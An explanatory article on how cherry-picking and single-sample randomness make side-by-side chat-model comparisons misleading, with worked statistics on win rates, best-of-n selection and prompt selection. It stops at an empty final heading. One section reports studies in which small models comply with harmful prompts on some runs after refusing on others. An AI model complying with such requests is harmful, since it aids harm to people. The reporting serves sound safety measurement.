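# Cherry-picking and single-sample bias in side-by-side comparisons of chat models

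## What a side-by-side comparison shows and leaves out

A side-by-side comparison shows two chat models' responses to the same prompt next to each other for a reader to judge. A chat model is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that replies to typed messages, called prompts. AI companies put these comparisons on launch pages, researchers include them in papers, reviewers build articles around them, and many users make their own. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 people, nearly all of them technical, in which 82% had tested models informally. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and reading outputs side by side.

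A side-by-side comparison can mislead through cherry-picking, which is choosing prompts or responses because they favour the conclusion the author wants. It can also mislead through single-sample bias, which is treating one response as typical of the model that gave it. Readers can make this mistake even when the author did not cherry-pick.

A typical example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5*, the launch page for a model released on 27 February 2025. The prompt was "I'm going through a tough time after failing a test". GPT-4.5's reply was a few sentences long, with sympathy, reassurance that one test does not define a person, and an offer to talk or provide a distraction. The older model, which the technology news site BGR identified as GPT-4o, gave one sentence of sympathy and then six numbered suggestions, including speaking to a teacher and drawing up a study plan. Under the two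 replies, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 has greater "EQ" and "knows when to invite further conversation". OpenAI did not say how it chose the prompt or the replies.

### The choices behind a pair

The choice of prompt can favor one model. For example, a message about failing a test suits a model with a warm default tone, because many people who have just failed want sympathy before advice. OpenAI's launch page *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) shows four pairs of responses, each under a heading that announces an improvement. Under the heading on refusals and disclaimers is a question about long-distance archery, which the older model answered only after a long preamble about what it could not help with. Under the heading on stronger writing is a poem about a retiring mailman. Such examples are a sensible way to explain a product, but they don't show how often the improvement occurs.

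The model may also have received text the reader cannot see. Developers usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the user's message, and some services add notes from earlier chats. In one of the four GPT-5.3 prompts, the user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The new model's reply includes the sentence "You're actually moving to New York soon", but nothing in the displayed prompt refers to a move. Either the model had information that OpenAI left out of the display, or it invented the move. Readers would need to know which to judge whether the sentence is thoughtful or fabricated.

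A side-by-side comparison can also leave out the models' settings. Many current models let the user choose how long they reason before replying. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a slider for this in August 2026, but the same page compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant on a question about cycling to the beach without giving the slider's position. Using the default settings does not fully solve the problem. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, while its predecessor, Opus 5, ran at high, so a tester who compares the two at their defaults changes both the model and the effort level.

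There is still a good case for testing models with their default settings. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that people use a service that bundles the model with a system prompt and default settings. They also point out that giving every model the same settings creates a false equivalence, because a given setting affects different models differently. On this view, testers should use the defaults and report them.

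The author also decides how many times to run the prompt and which response to print. A response from a single run is a random draw, but the best of ten is not, and the reader can't tell from the page which one was printed. Cutting a long response down to its best paragraph has a similar effect.

Comparisons also differ in how they present the replies. GPT-4.5's launch page put its reply first, while both 2026 pages put the newer model's reply second. The replies usually appear under the models' names, often with a caption naming the winner. Under the cycling chat, OpenAI called the newer model's reply "the stronger answer", and its first reason was that the reply immediately addresses the rider's actual concern.

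### How a chat model produces a response

A chat model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the response ends. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product over its tokens:

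$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it, so a small early difference can make two replies diverge. This is why ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time.

A model's response distribution for a prompt is the set of responses the model could give, each with its probability. A sample is one response drawn from that distribution. A reply printed on a launch page is at best one sample from a distribution the reader never sees. The distribution depends on the system prompt and settings as well as the model.

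A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each draw. At low temperatures the most likely tokens get nearly all the probability, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the single most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same response. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

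The responses differed because of rounding. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When Thinking Machines used calculations that do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, also identifies the number and version of the graphics chips as sources of variation. It found that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

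Temperature 0 matters little to someone reading a launch page. Ordinary chat services run with some randomness, and outside testers cannot always turn it off. For example, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as a setting that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. Even a perfectly repeatable response would only be the one that a particular rule picks from the distribution of possible responses, and users on normal settings would still get others.

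### The quantity a reader wants

People who read a comparison in order to choose a model will go on to send prompts of their own and get fresh responses. What they want to know is how likely a judge is to prefer a random response from model A to a random response from model B, on a random prompt from a stated prompt population. The prompt population is the range of prompts about which the comparison is meant to tell us something, for example "questions that undergraduates ask about statistics homework". The probability is A's win rate against B:

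$$W(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A(x),\, b \sim B(x)} \left[\Pr(a \succ b \mid x)\right]$$

Here *P* is the prompt population, *A(x)* and *B(x)* are the two response distributions for prompt *x*, and the last term is the probability that a judge prefers *a* to *b*. To estimate the full expression, a tester draws a prompt, draws one response from each model, asks a judge which is better, and averages the results over many repetitions. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the same definition to compare two versions of Google's Gemma model on 900 prompts. The tester also needs a rule for ties, and a common one counts a tie as half a win for each model.

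Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a mathematical reason for using the win rate. They set two conditions on any score based only on judges' preferences between pairs of responses. For one prompt and one fixed response from each model, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the response from the model being scored. The score must also weight each combination of prompt and responses by how often it occurs. They prove that the only scores that meet both conditions are win rates, including versions that transform the preference probabilities without changing their order. Without the second condition, a score can give responses weights that don't match how often the model generates them. A launch-page pair is an extreme case, since it puts all the weight on one prompt and one response from each model. The proof covers only preferences,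 so a buyer who cares about price or factual errors also needs other measures.

For example, suppose that on the failed-test prompt model A gives a warm reply 60% of the time and a list of advice 40% of the time, while model B does the reverse. Suppose also that judges always prefer the warm reply and call two replies of the same kind a tie. Then A wins 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons, B wins 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and 48% are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 60%. A is the better model on this prompt by this measure, but about one random pair in six would show a warm reply from B and a list of advice from A.

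### Chance, selection and poor coverage

A display can misrepresent the win rate through chance, through selection, or because its prompts cover the wrong ground. These errors need different remedies.

Even when the author chooses a pair fairly, chance affects the result. If each pair in the invented example scores 1 for a win by A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, the average over many random pairs is 0.60, which is exactly the win rate. A single unselected pair is therefore an unbiased estimate of the win rate, but a very noisy one. No single pair can score 0.60, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

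The choice of prompts also introduces chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions drawn. Their variances add up to the total variance. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, another equally good set of 100 questions would typically move a score by about 5, so B's lead of 2 means little. Running the models again on the same questions would not reveal this. A display with one prompt and one response from each model doesn't average over either kind of noise.

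Selecting which replies to print changes the average itself. In the invented example, an author who reruns both models until A is warm and B produces a list will print that same pair every time. This could happen even if the two models were identical, as long as each sometimes gives both kinds of reply. Wang makes a related distinction between ways of reducing prediction noise. Averaging over many answers or fixing the random seed leaves a model's expected score unchanged, while lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote can shift it. Printing the best of several attempts also shifts it, by design. An author can select a response without being dishonest, and perhaps without noticing, by assuming that a strange reply from the favoured model means something went wrong and trying again.

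Poor coverage means that the prompts do not represent the use in question. Sampling more replies to the same prompts does not fix this. If OpenAI had published a thousand random replies from each model to the failed-test message, a programmer would still have learned nothing about how well either model writes code. The August 2026 page illustrates its update with one conversation about a bike ride, although by OpenAI's count a billion people a week use ChatGPT, for purposes ranging from quick questions to complex decisions.

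Itzhak and colleagues measured how much changing the prompts can change a comparison's result. They compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on 100 short programming problems. If only one model's code passed the benchmark's own tests, that model won. Otherwise, language models judged the responses from the point of view of an imagined user. For a beginner student, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons on the original problems, but 77% when the researchers rewrote them the way such a student might ask them. With neutral rewording, it won 6%. For an advanced developer, rewriting the problems to match the user lowered GPT-5.1's win rate from 91% to 58%.

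The reversal probably has to do with style, since GPT-5.1 tended to give brief solutions and the smaller model wrote like a tutor until the prompt asked for something else. I would not rely on the exact figures.

 

The judges were language models, and on the rewritten prompts their agreement with a small group of human annotators was low and inconclusive. The experiment also covered only short coding tasks. The direction of the result still matters, because the judges compared the same models and their preference changed with the prompts.

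In statistics, an estimate is biased when its average over repeated draws differs from the true value. A random response has no such bias, so the name "single-sample bias" can be confusing. The mistake is in what a reader infers from the response. BGR's report on GPT-4.5 is a clear example. OpenAI had shown only one GPT-4o response about a failed test, but BGR wrote that if readers mention a failed test, the model "will provide you with a long list" of ways to feel better.

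Haase and colleagues call this the sampling fallacy and compare it to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in experimental psychology, in which researchers treat the particular stimuli they happened to use as if they involved no chance. An analyst who ignores this variation attributes it to something else, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of model. Some of the contrast in the GPT-4.5 pair may well be a real difference between the models, and OpenAI's human testers did prefer GPT-4.5 more often than not, but one pair is not enough to separate that difference from chance.

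OpenAI claims more in its caption than BGR did. A model that "knows when" to invite conversation must also recognise when a user would rather have the information, but the pair contains only one message, and nobody recorded what that user wanted.

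## How much one response can differ from the next

In 2022 OpenAI compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. In one published example, OpenAI gave both models a short piece of code and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, such as "to store the value of C[0]", and chose none of them. InstructGPT explained that the list stores values of the binomial coefficient as the function runs, which OpenAI described as not quite correct. OpenAI noted in the caption that GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time.

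Without that last remark, a reader would conclude that GPT-3 could not do the task. A second run had a 50% chance of producing an answer, and the chance of three runs all failing was only one in eight. Both models are long obsolete, but their successors still sample their responses at random, and researchers have since measured how much this randomness matters.

### An experiment with 12,000 responses

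Haase and colleagues used a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, in this case a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the prompt. One was a plain baseline, five used popular techniques, such as telling the model it is the most creative person on the planet, and four made small changes, such as adding typing errors. In December 2025 they sent each version 100 times to each of 12 models. An automated scorer rated every idea for originality from 1 to 5, and each response's score was the average of its ideas' ratings. The researchers also counted the ideas in each response.

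They then split the variation in scores between its sources with a mixed-effects model:

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr}$$

Here *Y* is the score of model *m* on prompt *p* in run *r*, and μ is the overall average. The term α is how far a model's average score is above or below μ, and β is the same for a prompt. The combined term αβ covers cases where a prompt suits one model better than others. The remainder, ε, is the variation between runs of the same model on the same prompt. Dividing each term's variance by the total variance gives that term's share of the variation.

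| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run to run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

(The 10.8% is what remains after subtracting the other three sources.) For the number of ideas, a third of the variation came from rerunning the same prompt. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 216 ideas in response to the baseline prompt, with a standard deviation of 132, so lists of 90 and 340 would both be ordinary.

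The run-to-run share for originality is smaller, but it probably understates the problem for someone reading a launch page. Each originality score is an average over all the ideas in a response, often dozens, which smooths out much of the luck. The 12 models also ranged widely, from Mistral Nemo, a small open model, to Gemini 3 Pro, which increases the share of variation due to the model. A launch page usually compares a model with its predecessor or a close rival, where the real gap is narrower and chance accounts for more of the difference the reader sees.

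The experiment also covered only one task. Haase and colleagues expect run-to-run variation to matter in open-ended writing generally, but they warn that the shares could differ for code or mathematics. Some of the run-to-run variation may come from changes on the companies' servers rather than from random sampling.

### How often the worse model wins

A simple calculation shows what this kind of variation does to a single pair. Suppose that the quality of responses to some prompt follows a normal distribution for both models, with the same standard deviation σ, and that model A's average is half a standard deviation higher than model B's. Take one random response from each. The difference between them has an average of 0.5σ and a standard deviation of √2σ, because the variances of independent draws add up. Model B wins whenever the difference falls below zero:

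$$\Pr(B \text{ wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.36$$

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A's win rate is 64%, so more than a third of fair single pairs show the worse model ahead.

If a tester averages *n* responses from each model instead, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks to σ√(2/*n*), and the probability that B comes out ahead becomes

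$$\Phi\!\left(-0.5\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

With ten responses each, this is about 13%. Getting it below 5% takes 22 responses each. The numbers depend heavily on the size of the gap:

| A's lead, in standard deviations | One response each | Ten each | Thirty each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 13% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 1% | under 0.01% |

Averaging helps a tester learn which model is better on average, but it doesn't help users, who still get one response at a time. If A leads by half a standard deviation, B would still give them the better response 36% of the time.

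In Haase and colleagues' results, the risk of misranking two models from one response each depends on the prompt. On the baseline prompt, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 4.03 for originality and Grok 4.1 averaged 3.52, with standard deviations of about 0.1, so a random pair of responses would almost never put them in the wrong order. On the "most creative person" prompt, Grok averaged 4.39 and Gemini 4.34, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.08. If those scores are roughly normal, a random pair would put Gemini ahead about 38% of the time.

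### Refusals that change between runs

A model can refuse a dangerous request in one run and comply in the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how often this happens. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) and ran each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. An LLM judge (a language model that assesses other models' responses) labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

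The label changed at least once in 20 runs for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Mixing temperatures caused some of this variation. In five runs at temperature 1.0 alone, the label changed for 13% to 24% of the prompts. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers, so a side-by-side comparison could have shown any of these outcomes. Requests for copyrighted material were the least stable category by a wide margin. The small set of self-harm prompts was almost perfectly stable.

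This kind of flip rate makes single responses look less reliable than they are, because one odd run in 20 is enough to count as a flip. Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0 agreed with the verdict from many samples about 90% of the time. The judge's inconsistency alone also caused some flips, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model at temperature 0. Even so, an error on one prompt in ten is a lot for a comparison that shows only a few prompts.

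In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) looked at failures that only show up after many runs, testing four models at temperature 0 on about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark. For each model, fewer prompts looked free of failures after 100 runs per prompt than after three.

A few runs will often miss a rare failure. A model that fails on a prompt 5% of the time will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time, but it will pass 100 in a row less than 1% of the time. Three runs per prompt still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate across many prompts, but they can't show that a particular prompt is safe. Broadwater found that the estimates stabilized after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

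Even with 9,000 responses per model, the size of the gap between Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B depended on what counted as a failure. When only harmful responses counted, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Adding other cases from the same responses where the model should have refused raised the ratio to eleven. Also counting gibberish, which GPT-OSS produced in 6% of its responses and Gemma hardly ever, lowered it to two and a half.

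### Why a total can be steady

Scores varied much less in other repeated tests. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 993 practice questions for an exam on Scrum, a method of organising software teams. Each model took the whole exam five times with each of three prompt styles. The standard deviation of the scores between runs was never more than 0.6 percentage points, and the largest gap between the best and worst run was 1.6 points. Gemini 3 Flash always came first, GPT-5 mini second and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 third.

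These results are compatible with the safety studies, because a total can stay still while the answers under it change. Imagine a test of 1,000 questions on which a model always gets 850 right, always gets 50 wrong and has an even chance on the other 100. Its score will average 90%. Between any two runs, about 50 answers will change, but around 25 will go from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, so the changes nearly cancel. In general, if the model answers question *i* correctly with probability *pᵢ* and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of its score on *N* questions is

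$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

In the imaginary test this comes to half a percentage point.

By the same formula, the standard deviation of the Scrum scores could not have exceeded 1.6 points, even if every one of the 993 answers had been a coin toss. The highest standard deviation that Vilar and colleagues observed, 0.58 points, is about what 130 coin-toss questions would produce, although five runs give only a rough estimate. The steady totals are therefore good evidence for the ranking of the three models on this exam, but much weaker evidence that a model would give the same answer to a particular question twice.

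Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran three open models on school mathematics problems at temperature 0, with and without prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier calculations when prompts begin the same way. Turning caching on changed the text of 34% to 47% of the responses, but average accuracy moved by less than one point. For Qwen3-8B, the changes in correctness nearly cancelled out, with 1.5% of answers going from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right.

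Totals are not always this steady. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites 2024 research by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. Short tests can vary widely by chance. If a model has an independent 50% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A long test's score will also move if something, such as a change in the provider's software, pushes many answers in the same direction at once, because the cancelling depends on the changes being independent.

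### Temperature zero and the date of the test

Larsen's models changed their answers on 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0. This is partly due to the rounding effect behind the 80 different replies about Richard Feynman. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on its order. In an extreme example, a program that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

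Thinking Machines points out that a server given exactly the same set of requests would produce the same responses every time. A user can't control other users' requests, so the result is unpredictable to them.

People who run a model themselves can prevent most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, that slowed it down by about 34% on average. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that calculating with more digits removed almost all of the variation. Reviewers who use a company's chat window can't apply either method.

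Changes in software can matter more than the load on the server. When Verma reran Qwen3-8B on an unchanged setup, fewer than 1% of the responses differed. More than half differed after he switched to another package for computing attention, a core step in these models, even though both packages do the same mathematics. A provider could make a similar change without altering the model or telling anyone.

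One of Verma's own results also shrank when he repeated the experiment. In a single run testing how other requests affect a reply, one type of model gave two different responses to a prompt and another gave four. Over five repeats, the counts were one and two. The second type still varied more, but Verma dropped the original numbers as fragile.

Testing at temperature 0 can also misrepresent how a model usually performs. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS-20B failed about 8% of the time at temperature 0 and about 3% at temperature 0.8. A tester who used temperature 0 to be careful would have made the model look worse than it is at a setting closer to ordinary use.

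Performance may also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent the same physics problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no significant long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in the average scores and moved the expected score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that providers sacrifice some quality when servers are busy, but they could not observe the servers.

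For one response, the time of day would matter much less than chance. The 20% refers to averages of ten responses, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26. The study also covers only one problem and a model that was already old. Still, a tester who runs model A on Monday morning and model B on Saturday night may add a difference unrelated to the models. Alternating between them in the same session avoids this.

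Sometimes nobody can repeat a test because the models are no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared eight open models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. A comparison needs to state its date and the exact model versions, and saved responses may soon be the only evidence left.

### More samples or more prompts

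Repeated samples of one prompt say little about the rest of the prompt population, because the gap between two models changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose a tester uses *m* prompts and draws *n* pairs of responses for each. If τ is the standard deviation of the true gap across prompts, the variance of the estimated average gap is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{mn}$$

Increasing *n* shrinks only the second term. More prompts shrink both.

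Suppose the half-standard-deviation gap between the two models in the earlier example is now their average gap over the whole prompt population, and τ is also 0.5σ. If a tester collects 100 pairs from one randomly chosen prompt, the worse model will come out ahead about 17% of the time. Even a million pairs would only lower this to 16%, because the model that is worse on average is better on that share of prompts. With one pair from each of 100 prompts, the chance falls below one in a thousand. Repeated samples are still the right choice when the question is about a single prompt, such as how often a model gives instructions for making a particular poison.

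A model's rank can change a lot with the prompt. For each of ten versions of the bottle prompt, Haase and colleagues ranked the models by average originality over 100 runs, then measured how much each model's rank varied across the versions. Gemini 3 Pro always came first or second, so its rank variance was 0.18. Grok 4.1 had a variance of 8.32, coming first on the "most creative person" prompt and eleventh on the one that asked for step-by-step thinking.

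Haase and colleagues conclude that a single sample is riskier for Grok than for Gemini, but the rank variances only show that a single *prompt* is riskier. On the baseline prompt, Grok's scores varied no more from run to run than Gemini's. Another thousand runs of the "most creative person" prompt would have confirmed Grok's lead there without revealing its eleventh place elsewhere. All ten prompts asked for uses of a plastic bottle, so differences between unrelated tasks could easily be larger.

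Even a couple of dozen prompts may be too few to rank several models. Sarkar scored eight models on how consistently they picked out the rules and conditions in a written prompt, using at most 22 prompts per model. He then redrew the prompts at random thousands of times, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again each time. The model in last place stayed there in 99% of the redraws, but the two at the top each kept their places in only 68%, and the four in the middle in 27% to 48%.

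## What happens when someone chooses the prompts and responses

Random variation averages out over many responses if a tester keeps all of them, but if someone picks from them, the variation helps whichever model that person favours. Authors choose which prompts to use, how to set up the rival model and which responses to print. Someone then decides whether to publish the comparison at all. These choices can make a comparison misleading even when every printed response is genuine.

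### Choosing the response

In best-of-n selection, an author generates n responses and shows only the best one. If the quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, the best of five random responses is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the model's mean. Most of the gain comes from the first few responses, as the average rises only to 1.54 standard deviations for the best of ten and 1.87 for the best of 20.

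These effects are large compared with the gaps between competing models. In the earlier example where model A led model B by half a standard deviation, B won 36% of fair single pairs. If B's supporter generates two responses and shows the better one against one random response from A, B wins 52% of the time. If the supporter picks the best of ten, B wins 81% of the time.

Suppose the two models are identical, and an author shows the best of ten responses from one and a single random response from the other. All 11 responses come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. Ten of them belong to the first model, so it wins with probability 10/11, or about 91%. If the author picks the best of n responses instead of ten, the probability is n/(n+1), whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as there are no ties.

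In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, has a win rate of at most n/(n+1) against a single response from the same model, counting a tie as half a win. Ties can make the win rate much lower. In one of their examples, a model is equally likely to give a good or a bad answer. The selected answer's win rate is then at most 75%, however many candidates there are, because the unselected answer is good half the time and the selected one can only tie with it. They study best-of-n selection as a way to improve the replies users receive, and a company that ran it for every user would be right to display the results.

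An author may also keep regenerating until a reply seems good enough. If a share *w* of the model's replies would pass, the author needs 1/*w* attempts on average, and Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate against a single reply from the same model is

$$1 - \frac{w}{2}$$

The chosen reply beats every reply that would have failed and, on average, half of those that would have passed. An author who reruns only the worst tenth of replies, thinking each is a glitch, gets a win rate of 55%. An author who accepts only replies in the best fifth gets 90%, with an average of five attempts. Always generating five replies and choosing the best gives 83%.

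Giving both models ten attempts and showing the best is fairer, but it favors a model whose responses vary more. On the "most creative person" prompt in Haase and colleagues' experiment, Grok 4.1's average originality score was only 0.05 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but its scores varied about twice as much. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of ten responses would average 4.62 for Grok and 4.46 for Gemini, a gap about three times as large as the real one.

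### Measured effects of choosing outputs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how much selection improves the chat responses shown in papers or on launch pages. The evidence comes from an old language model, images and model-written research.

Critics accused *The Economist* of printing only the most coherent and funniest replies from its interview with GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professional poets and had it write several continuations of each. Each participant compared ten GPT-2 poems with the human originals. Some participants saw the continuations that the researchers thought were best, and others saw continuations drawn at random.

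Participants preferred the GPT-2 poem in 38% of pairs when the researchers had picked it and in 33% when it was chosen at random. A separate group tried to identify the poem written by a human. They were right in an average of 6.55 rounds out of ten with random GPT-2 poems, but in only 5.37 with picked ones, which was not reliably better than guessing. A reader who saw only the results for the picked poems would have concluded that people could not tell GPT-2 from a professional poet.

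Poems from later models could pass as human-written without anyone picking the best ones. *GPT Poetry* describes an experiment that used the first five poems ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in each poet's style, regardless of quality. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* that participants could not tell which poems came from the model and tended to rate them more highly than the human-written poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

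For images, the best measurement is in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), which used image generators from 2024. The researchers made more than 3,000 images and kept the 450 that looked most like real photographs. They then reused the prompts behind 39 of these to generate 482 new images, without selecting among them. Thousands of website visitors judged whether the images were real. The picked images looked more real than 84% of the new ones. For one prompt, visitors correctly identified the picked image as AI-generated in 37% of judgements. For 12 new images from that prompt, the figure ranged from 42% to 83%, with a median of 59%.

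Keeping 450 of 3,000 images means keeping roughly one in seven, for which the formula n/(n+1) would predict about 87%. This is close to 84% partly by luck, since the researchers had also refined their prompts and had to guess what would fool other people.

The best-of-n formula assumes that the reader judges responses the same way as the person who chose them. *MIRAI* (2026) compared pieces of model-written research chosen by a scoring model, also called MIRAI, with pieces chosen by a language model and with unselected pieces. When the scoring model was the judge, its picks beat unselected pieces every time and beat the language model's picks 96% of the time. A separate LLM judge preferred the language model's picks to the scoring model's by 62% to 22%, with the rest tied. It preferred both sets of picks to unselected pieces, but the language model's by a wider margin.

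If the author picks the best of ten responses from a model, and the author's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the reader's, the reader would typically rate the chosen response only 0.77 standard deviations above the model's average. The reader would prefer it to a random response from the same model about 70% of the time, compared with 91% if their ratings agreed completely.

### Choosing the prompts

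An author who chooses the prompts can mislead readers even if they print one random response from each model for each prompt. Suppose a reader is deciding whether model A wins on 60% of prompts or only 40%. The author shows three prompts, and A wins on all of them.

If these were the only three prompts the author tried, the result has a probability of 0.6³ = 21.6% under the first possibility and 0.4³ = 6.4% under the second. The likelihood ratio is 3.4 to 1 in favour of A. A reader who began with even odds should now be about 77% confident that A is the better model.

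If the author tried 20 prompts and chose three that A won, the relevant probability is that A wins *at least* three of the 20. Even if A wins on only 40% of prompts, that probability is 99.6%. The likelihood ratio is then 1.004 to 1, so the reader learns almost nothing from the three wins.

| Prompts tried | Chance of at least three wins if A wins 60% | Chance if A wins 40% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
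| 3 | 21.6% | 6.4% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 98.8% | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 1.004 |

The full results would have been much more useful, because the reader would see the same three pairs whether A won 12 of the 20 or only those three. The likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in A's favour if A won 12, and 292 to 1 against A if it won only three.

An author can cherry-pick prompts without meaning to hide anything. Someone who wants three examples of an improvement might try prompts until three of them work. This takes an average of five prompts if model A wins 60% of the time and 7.5 if it wins 40%. The two or three additional failures in the second case are easy to dismiss as bad examples. Choosing prompts before seeing any responses avoids this problem, even if the prompts come from one user's own work.

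### A bad method that wins 20 times out of 20

Researchers who compare algorithms face the same temptation when choosing data sets. They use the UCR archive, a collection of time series such as heart recordings, to test methods for sorting series into classes. A standard method gives each series the label of its closest match in the training data. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018), written by the archive's maintainers, includes a mock extract from a paper about a new way of measuring closeness, called FQT. In the extract's table, FQT has a lower error rate than the standard measure on all 20 data sets, by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points.

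The numbers were real, but FQT, short for "First Quarter Truncation", only threw away the first 25% of every series. It lowered the error rate by at least one point on 19 of the 85 data sets then in the archive, and lost or drew on the other 66. The losses were generally larger than the wins. On one set of medical images, accuracy fell by 23 points.

Dau and colleagues point out that when researchers report on only a subset of the data sets, an outsider can't tell whether the subset was chosen before the results were known. They don't accuse these researchers of trying to deceive anyone. Between about 2006 and 2011, researchers could use the archive only after informally pledging to test on every data set, but some still tested on only a few. The maintainers accept a subset if researchers justify it, and they praise one team that used 17 small data sets and explained that its algorithm was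 slow.

Choosing the data sets can make sensible methods look better too. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on different combinations of data sets. By choosing four data sets, an author could present any one of six methods as the best, and any one of ten as among the top three. With six data sets, any one of ten could still make the top three. The paper's definition of cherry-picking includes "deliberate or random" choices of too few data sets, so an author can cherry-pick without meaning to.

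The same thing can happen with prompts. In the earlier example, the model that was worse on average was truly better on about 16% of prompts, so an author who tried 100 could expect to find about 16 that favour it. A second run usually won't reproduce a lucky response, but it would reproduce the model's advantage on those prompts, just as anyone who repeated the FQT experiment on the same 20 data sets would get 20 wins.

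### Choosing the pair

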